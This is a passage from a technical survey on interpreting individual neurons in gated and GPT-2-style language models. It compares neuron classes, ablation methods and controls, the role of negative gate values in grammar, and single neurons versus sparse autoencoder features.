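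### The apparent reversal from GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues plotted each neuron's input-output cosine against how often it was active in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M. Almost all the very frequently active neurons had input and output vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the model. They listed this among the results they didn't fully understand.

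Strong depletion thus seems to occur in the early layers of GPT-2 and the late layers of gated models. This difference and OPT's early token detectors are Gerstner and Schütze's main evidence that the internal structure of gated models is "quite different" from that of older ones.

One weakness of this comparison is that the GPT-2 result is about neurons that are active unusually often, while the result for gated models is a median over all neurons. A layer can have a positive median and still contain a group of strongly negative neurons.

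Oh and colleagues compared the input and output vectors of all neurons in both gated and ungated models. In GPT-2 Small, the share of neurons whose two vectors point in opposing directions rises from the early to the late layers, as it does in gated models. (Their weight comparison leaves out the normalisation gain, so a tester should repeat it with the gain folded into the weights.) In the small GELU models they trained, which had 4 to 12 layers, the trend mostly ran the other way. Almost all early neurons had opposing vectors, but between a quarter and a half of those in the second half of the model did not. Ungated models evidently have no common depth pattern that gated models could reverse.

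The other weakness is that the models differ in much more than the gate, though some of the published results help to narrow down the cause:

- Size is an unlikely explanation for the positive median in early layers, because Qwen2.5-0.5B has it and is only slightly larger than GPT-2 Medium.
- RMSNorm isn't necessary for it either, since the two OLMo models use a form of LayerNorm.
- Rotary positions don't remove the early group of strongly negative neurons, because Pythia-160M has both.

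The models still differ in training data. An easy next step would be to run the same weight analysis on Pythia 6.9B and Phi-2, which would show whether newer and larger ungated models also have a positive early median.

### What the early layers do on real text

As the "again" neuron shows, a gated neuron's weights can mislead us about what it does on text. Oh and colleagues measured how each neuron's activation changes, on average over a sample of text, when the residual stream moves slightly in each direction. They then checked whether the neuron's output vector points along or against the direction that raises its activation.

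The two methods gave nearly opposite results for the first layer of OLMo-1B, one of Gerstner and Schütze's 12 models. The layer's weights look like enrichment, and only about one neuron in 200 has opposing input and output vectors. On text, all but about one in 200 deplete on average, meaning that they write against the direction they respond to.

The negative part of Swish causes this. Suppose a neuron has identical input and output vectors, so their cosine is 1. Its gate value is 3 on 5% of tokens and −1 on the other 95%. Swish turns these values into 2.86 and −0.27, which average −0.11 across tokens. A small push along the input vector therefore produces an output that opposes the push on average. If the gate value were 3 on 10% of tokens instead, the average would be +0.04, and the neuron would enrich with the same weights.

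Several results support this explanation. When Oh and colleagues left out the tokens with negative gate values, the sign from the weights matched the sign measured on text for 90–92% of neurons in every gated model. In a gated model that uses ReLU in the gate, which never outputs negative values, the two signs matched for 97% of neurons without leaving out any tokens. In the first layers of OLMo-1B, the share of neurons whose signs matched fell from 80% early in training to 17% by the end, while the share whose gate was closed on average rose from 18% to 84%.

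Oh and colleagues also trained SwiGLU and GELU models of about 124 million parameters on the same kind of web text, with three seeds of each. They gave the SwiGLU models 2,046 neurons per layer to keep the parameter counts nearly equal. This appears to be a rare neuron-level comparison of matched gated and ungated models, although it doesn't test for the GPT-2 families. The SwiGLU models developed the same disagreement as OLMo-1B, while the signs matched for 99% of neurons in the GELU models. Data, size and normalisation can't explain that difference, so the gate is very probably responsible.

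The average response also doesn't fully describe a neuron, because it combines many weak reactions with a few strong ones. In the example above, the neuron enriches strongly whenever its gate opens and depletes weakly the rest of the time. Early conditional enrichment neurons in Llama may likewise add related information in the contexts that open their gates, as Gerstner and Schütze propose, and still deplete slightly on average.

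The difference in weights is therefore weak evidence that the early layers of gated models do the opposite of GPT-2's. Before claiming that a gated neuron enriches, a tester should measure what the neuron writes along its input vector, separately for tokens with positive and negative gate values, and report how often each case occurs.

### Active neurons tend to write against what they read

In GPT-2, the most frequently active neurons have strongly negative input-output cosines, and this pattern recurs in OLMo-7B. Gerstner and Schütze used the GLUScope dataset and found a strong negative correlation in OLMo between cos(w_in, w_out) and how often the gate value is positive. Their published code runs the calculation for layer 15, and changing one number would run it for any other layer.

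Arbitrary signs can't produce this correlation, because neither quantity depends on them. The match with GPT-2 isn't exact, though. In GPT-2, the cosine uses the same vector, w_in, that determines (with its bias) how often the neuron is active. OLMo's cosine also uses w_in, but w_gate determines how often the gate is open.

Most of GPT-2's very active neurons have no match in models trained from other random seeds, so a search that compares individual neurons would miss this regularity, which is a property of the population as a whole.

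The results of Oh and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for the correlation seen in OLMo. If a neuron's gate is usually open, Swish is positive on average, and a negative cosine makes the neuron deplete. If the gate is usually closed, Swish is negative on average, and a positive cosine makes it deplete. Training that pushed most neurons to deplete on average would therefore produce the correlation. Something similar could happen in GPT-2. GELU slopes downwards below about −0.75, so a neuron that usually gets strongly negative inputs also responds in reverse.

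Most neurons seem to deplete in this average sense, with or without a gate. Oh and colleagues trained 405-million-parameter GELU models in which 83% of neurons wrote against the direction they responded to. For OLMo-1B, they picked the 16 neurons in each layer with the strongest relation between response and output, whether positive or negative. Of these 256 neurons, 243 wrote against what they responded to. Nobody knows why training favours this arrangement, and nobody has tested whether it accounts for the correlation with activity.

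### The GPT-2 families in the six classes

Gerstner and Schütze also sorted OLMo-7B's neurons by both schemes at once. The table includes their atypical neurons in the corresponding classes. The last column gives the share of each class that belongs to any GPT-2 family.

| Class | All neurons | Prediction | Suppression | Partition | Entropy | Attention deactivation | In any family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
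| Enrichment | 260 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 187 | 0 | 112 | 0 | 2 | 35.5% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 62 | 0 | 179 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 87 | 1 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 136 | 206 | 155 | 0 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 826 | 203 | 516 | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |

Conditional enrichment neurons make up 35% of the model's neurons but 5% of its prediction neurons. Depletion neurons make up 0.24% of the model's neurons but 14% of its prediction neurons. Depth probably explains part of these differences, because conditional enrichment neurons are most common in early-middle layers, while depletion and prediction neurons are concentrated near the end. A fairer test would compare prediction neurons only with other neurons from the same layer.

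A neuron can promote a word and still count as a depletion neuron. For example, it can detect that the residual stream points away from "these" and respond by adding "these". This promotes the word while reducing the direction the neuron detected, "minus these".

The figures for suppression neurons are less informative because their labels come from the unreliable sign rule. That rule uses the cosine between the gate and input vectors, which is geometrically constrained by the two cosines that define the classes, so the labels and classes aren't independent. The table includes only two entropy neurons and four attention-deactivation neurons, too few to show a pattern in either family.

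The new scheme complements the old one but can't replace it. It covers every neuron, whereas the GPT-2 families cover only 0.8% of the neurons in OLMo-7B. However, a class describes only how a neuron's output relates to its inputs, not which tokens it affects or whether it acts through the final normalisation. For example, two conditional enrichment neurons could share only their class, with one dealing with "well" and the other with "Ireland".

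The class also doesn't determine how a neuron behaves in each context. The "again" neuron is clearly a depletion neuron by its weights, but it reinforces "again" where that word fits. To show that a GPT-2 family exists in Llama, a tester still needs to run that family's own test, and can then use the six classes to describe the neurons it finds.

Gerstner and Schütze proposed that conditional enrichment neurons in early-middle layers add facts related to the preceding text, and that depletion neurons in the last layers remove information unnecessary for the next prediction. Their 2025 paper didn't include the ablations that could test this, leaving them for later work.

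A later version, *Weakening neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, 2026), divides neurons into strengthening and weakening ones. According to Oh and colleagues, it compares them with mismatched pairs, in which the input and output vectors come from different neurons. That is a better guide to chance than a fixed threshold of 0.5. The subtitle's phrase "outsize influence" is a causal claim about weakening neurons, which comparing weights cannot establish.

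## Testing a neuron's role by ablation

A neuron's weights show what it would write if it were active, but not whether the rest of the model depends on it. Another neuron may do the same job, and later layers may cancel what it writes. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured how the next gated MLP responds to a small vector added to the residual stream. Across ten gated models, the MLP cancelled 15% to 46% of the added vector on average, though it amplified between a fifth and a third of directions. A middle-layer neuron's effect on the logits can therefore differ considerably from its vocabulary effect.

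Ablation directly measures how much a model depends on a neuron. Gerstner and Schütze offered their readings of individual OLMo neurons only as possible interpretations, and ablation is the natural way to check them.

### Choosing a replacement value

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the activation carried, and only this kind of damage shows what the neuron contributes. Spoofing happens when the replacement value carries false information, for example when it normally indicates that the text is in French.

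Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a model component. The usual alternative is the component's mean output. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, zero ablation removes both the mean output and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A tester can also use the activation from another input chosen at random (resampling), or search for the constant that harms performance least, which Li and Janson call optimal ablation.

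Li and Janson compared these methods on a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean. Most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the percentages may not hold for single neurons.

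For a gated neuron, zero ablation is easier to justify, because the activation is close to zero whenever the gate value is far below zero. Zero and mean ablation give nearly the same result if the neuron's positive and negative activations average to about zero.

### When positive and negative activations cancel

An influential neuron can look useless if its positive and negative activations cancel out on average. Suppose a GPT-2 neuron and a gated neuron each raise the logit of "when" by 0.5 per unit of activation. The GPT-2 neuron's activation is 6 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest. The gated neuron's activation is 6 on 10% of tokens, −6 on another 10% and 0 on the rest.

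| | GPT-2 neuron | Gated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average change in the logit, zero ablation | −0.30 | 0 |
| Average change in the logit, mean ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of the change, mean ablation | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Mean ablation gives an average change of zero for every neuron, because the activations above the mean balance those below it. Zero ablation reveals that the GPT-2 neuron promotes "when", but it doesn't help with the gated neuron, whose mean activation is already zero. Ablating the gated neuron lowers the logit by 3 on a tenth of tokens and raises it by 3 on another tenth, and these changes cancel in the average.

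Averaging the change in loss can hide a neuron's effects because increases and decreases cancel out, so testers should report results separately for positive and negative activations, along with the average absolute change.

Mean ablation can also miss a neuron's role when the mean is calculated from the test prompts. If the neuron's activation is 6 on every prompt, the mean is 6, so replacing the activation with the mean changes nothing, even if the model's output depends on the neuron for every prompt. Calculating the mean from general text avoids this.

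### Ablating the activation, the gate or one sign combination

With a gated neuron, researchers can also choose what to ablate. The table shows the activation of a SwiGLU neuron after each of several interventions, for gate values of 3 and −1 and input values of 2 and −2. Each column heading gives the gate value and then the input value.

| Intervention | 3, 2 | 3, −2 | −1, 2 | −1, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
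| None | 5.7 | −5.7 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| Set the activation to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set negative gate values to zero | 5.7 | −5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Set positive gate values to zero | 0 | 0 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| Set positive activations to zero | 0 | −5.7 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Zero the activation only when both values are positive | 0 | −5.7 | −0.54 | 0.54 |

Replacing the activation tests the neuron's whole contribution, so it is the right default for testing whether a neuron belongs to a family. Intervening on one sign combination tests a narrower claim, such as that the "again" neuron supports its word when its gate value is slightly negative and its input value is positive. (Both values are negative in GLUScope, which uses weights with the signs of w_in and w_out flipped.) The effect of clipping positive activations to zero depends on the arbitrary signs of w_in and w_out. The interventions on the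 gate don't have this problem.

Fixing the gate at its mean is ambiguous because the mean can be taken before or after Swish. Suppose the gate value is 3 on 10% of tokens and −1 on the other 90%. Its mean is −0.6, which Swish turns into −0.21, but the mean of Swish's outputs is +0.04. These two numbers would multiply the input value by opposite signs, so a tester has to specify which one they used. Either way, the neuron still produces output, since its input value continues to vary.

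### Random and damage-matched controls

An ablation result needs at least two comparisons. The simpler one is to ablate the same number of random neurons from the same layer, using the same method, and to repeat this with several random sets. Using the same layer matters because damage to an early layer passes through all the later ones.

Random neurons are a weak control if the chosen neurons write unusually large vectors, because removing the chosen neurons would probably damage the model more, whatever their function. A stronger control is to ablate enough other neurons to do the same overall damage. If two ablations each raise the average loss by 0.01 nats, but only one makes "when" much less likely where it is the correct next word, general damage doesn't explain the difference.

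### Removing only the negative gate values

Kong and colleagues used both controls in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, which tests whether models use negative gate values. They studied the gated models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base.

They first recorded each neuron's gate values on Wikipedia text and rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between each neuron's distribution and a normal (Gaussian) one. In its simplest form, this distance is the average gap between two sets of values after both are sorted and paired in order. Neurons with a large distance tend to give very different gate values to nearly identical inputs.

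Kong and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the highest scores in each layer (about 143 of 14,336 in Llama) and set their negative gate values to zero, leaving positive values unchanged. They measured general damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 6.5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens. Applying the same change to 2% of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and applying it to 5% doubled perplexity in Qwen. Changing random neurons had far less effect.

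The matched control was the same change made to the neurons with the most Gaussian distributions, with more neurons included until perplexity had risen as much as it did with the unusual 1%. For the benchmark tests, this took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

They tested grammar with two benchmarks, BLiMP and TSE, which contain pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

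| Model | Benchmark | Unaltered | Unusual 1% | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

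Llama and Mistral's scores fell almost to chance on TSE, which covers a few demanding constructions. Scores on BLiMP, which covers grammar more broadly, dropped by only 2 to 5 points. In Qwen the effect was smaller on both benchmarks, and the matched control also lowered scores somewhat.

Kong and colleagues then ran eight tests of other abilities, including science questions, reading comprehension and common sense. Each cell below gives the scores for the unaltered model, the model with the unusual 1% changed and the matched control.

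| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 53.4 / 48.6 / 38.1 | 52.3 / 52.4 / 43.5 | 56.9 / 51.5 / 54.2 |
| ARC Easy | 81.1 / 76.2 / 60.4 | 78.2 / 77.0 / 65.2 | 80.0 / 75.5 / 78.0 |
| BoolQ | 82.1 / 74.9 / 67.0 | 82.1 / 79.8 / 71.4 | 83.0 / 81.9 / 82.2 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 / 75.3 / 69.4 | 80.4 / 79.4 / 72.5 | 78.6 / 78.8 / 74.7 |
| PIQA | 81.2 / 78.8 / 76.6 | 82.3 / 81.9 / 76.8 | 79.3 / 79.1 / 78.6 |
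| SciQ | 94.6 / 95.4 / 85.3 | 94.0 / 95.1 / 83.7 | 96.1 / 96.0 / 94.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.2 / 39.8 / 42.9 | 42.6 / 41.4 / 46.1 | 52.3 / 50.9 / 54.8 |
| WinoGrande | 73.9 / 70.4 / 66.3 | 73.9 / 71.1 / 61.6 | 72.8 / 69.5 / 68.6 |
| Average | 73.8 / 69.9 / 63.3 | 73.2 / 72.3 / 65.1 | 74.9 / 72.9 / 73.2 |

The matched control did more harm on seven of the eight tests in Llama and Mistral. In those two models, the unusual neurons' negative gate values therefore matter more for grammar, while the ordinary neurons' negative gate values matter more for other abilities. In Qwen, the control did more harm on only four tests, and changing the unusual neurons did slightly more harm on average. Only two of the three models therefore support the claim of a clean split between grammar and everything else.

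Results within Llama support the link to grammar. Compared with the matched control, changing the unusual neurons made determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation harder to predict, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Early layers mattered most. Changing these neurons in only the first four layers raised errors by 20% on words such as "ever", which usually need a negative context.

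Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of Swish's output for negative gate values without changing its size. Doing this to the most unusual 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, much more than setting the values to zero did. They conclude that the sign itself carries information. Part of the difference may arise because reversing a value's sign changes it twice as much as setting it to zero. For example, −0.27 changes by 0.54 instead of 0.27.

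The experiment changed thousands of neurons at once, so we can't tell from it what any one of them does. Its controls also don't match the amount of output removed from each neuron. Controls with similarly large outputs at negative gate values would help separate the effect of a neuron's unusual distribution from the effect of its output size.

### The same gap in GPT-2-style models

Pythia, which is ungated, has neurons of the same kind. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, neuron 5176 in the second MLP separates similar inputs such as "for" and "the". For eight of the ten pairs it separated most, both inputs to the nonlinearity were negative, but one was further below zero. GELU maps −0.75 to −0.17 and −3 to almost zero, so some of the difference survives. Clamping the negative values of such neurons also damaged Pythia's grammar, and the damage grew during training as the neurons'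 distributions became less Gaussian.

The original GPT-2 families may therefore leave out some of what neurons do with negative inputs. The variance-based label test would easily miss it. If a neuron's activation is 4 on 2% of tokens and between −0.17 and 0 on the rest, the rare large values produce a variance of about 0.31, and the small negative values can add at most about 0.007. A grammatical label that explained all the variation among those small values would score only about 0.02.

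A difference between the families in GPT-2 and Llama could thus come from examining negative values more closely in Llama, so a fair comparison has to apply the same sign-specific tests to both models. In Llama, Kong and colleagues found fewer cases in which both members of a widely separated pair were negative, but their method can't establish how much grammar depends on those cases. Zeroing negative values makes such pairs identical but leaves other pairs partly separated, and the researchers treat the resulting correlation with grammatical errors as only suggestive.

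### Training a model to do without negative gate values

Dam and Gopalakrishnan intervened on negative gate values through training. In many gated models, each layer's output partly opposes the previous layer's output. They traced this mainly to neurons whose output vectors point in the same direction as their input vectors. When their gates are closed, these neurons subtract a little of what they read.

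They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. In the middle layers they measured, the average cosine between adjacent layers' contributions went from −0.184 to +0.021, so the cancellation disappeared. The same extra training with an unchanged gate left the cosine at −0.170. Removing the negative part raised the loss by 0.165 nats, or about 18% higher perplexity. One run with Llama-3.2-1B gave the same pattern.

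Removing negative gate outputs did less harm when models were trained without them from the start. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained small 51-million-parameter models this way and, with two seeds, couldn't detect any difference in loss. Evidently a finished model can depend on negative gate values even if a similar model could have learned to do without them. If ablation harms grammar in a Llama model, it shows that this model relies on negative gate values for grammar, but not that gated models in general need them.

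The subtraction also isn't specific to particular features. The next MLP's output opposed the previous layer's output no more strongly than it opposed that layer's output at another token. A layer's opposition to a prediction neuron's output is therefore not evidence that the model is specifically suppressing that prediction.

### Evidence for single neurons as the unit

All these tests assume that a single neuron is a sensible thing to study. Many researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They hope that each feature stands for one concept.

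Arora and colleagues used their subject-verb agreement task to compare neurons with such features in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" and not "has". They chose which neurons to leave running by estimating each one's effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, and held the rest at their means. They judged the selected set by two measures:

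faithfulness = [m(set only) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all but the set) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

Here m is the average logit difference when only the named neurons run normally. If m is 4 when all neurons run normally, 0 when none do, 3.8 when only those in the set do, and 0.2 when only those outside the set do, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect set would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

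About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons could be lower. It took about as many autoencoder features to do equally well. The result was similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so it isn't limited to one gated model.

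Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the individual entries of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes the contributions of all the layer's neurons. Sets made from those entries had to be about 100 times larger. A better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. Neurons are also exact, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity with some error.

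Mean ablation makes these sets look more self-sufficient than they are, because the other neurons still supply their average output. Arora and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with zero ablation, and the neuron sets were again smaller than those from the other representations they tested.

They also tested a single neuron, 23.8079, in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2. For most of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Multiplying the activation suits gated neurons because the result doesn't depend on the arbitrary signs of the weights.

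Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may have let models pack in more features while keeping activity sparse. But a small set of neurons can carry much of a signal without gates. In Pythia-1B, which is ungated, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found 18 neurons and one attention head that carry much of the agreement signal, as reported in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. Replacing their activations with the mean removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. The researchers picked the set partly by hand and searched only one main route through the model, so its size isn't directly comparable with that of Llama's set.

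### The objection that neurons mix concepts

A small set of neurons can control agreement even if each also does many other things. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* states the general objection that each neuron contributes to several features of a computation, and that these features vary with context. If so, a label based on one context will be wrong or incomplete in others.

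Avrahamy and colleagues found evidence of such mixing in two gated models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They drew 100 random neurons from each of two layers per model and searched near each neuron's weight vector for directions with high kurtosis over the vocabulary. Each such direction, which they call a vocabulary channel, affects a small set of tokens. They then removed one channel at a time from the weight vector:

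w_ablated = w − (w·v)·v

where v is the channel, scaled to length 1. If w is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the new vector is (0, 4), which no longer reads the first direction but still reads the second. Removing a channel from the gate vector suppressed the neuron's response to matching text and largely preserved its response to other text. Ablating the whole neuron would have removed all these responses together.

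The channels also explained more of the range of inputs that activate a neuron than autoencoder features did, scoring 0.49 to 0.60 compared with 0.36 to 0.49, where chance is 0.20. Much of that range is still unexplained. The number of channels also doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron contains, because the procedure ran 50 searches on every weight vector.

Arora and colleagues show that neurons are a practical unit for finding what controls a particular behaviour in a gated model, while Avrahamy and colleagues show that one label often doesn't cover everything a neuron responds to. This objection applies less to the GPT-2 families than to randomly chosen neurons, because the families' tests select for unusually clear functions. However, a neuron that passes a family's test may still have a second function.

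A tester can check whether a neuron has a role beyond its label by ablating it only on tokens that the label doesn't cover. For a neuron labelled as promoting "when", these are positions where "when" is neither the next token nor a plausible one. If ablation changes the model's predictions there about as much as it does where "when" fits, the label describes only part of what the neuron does.
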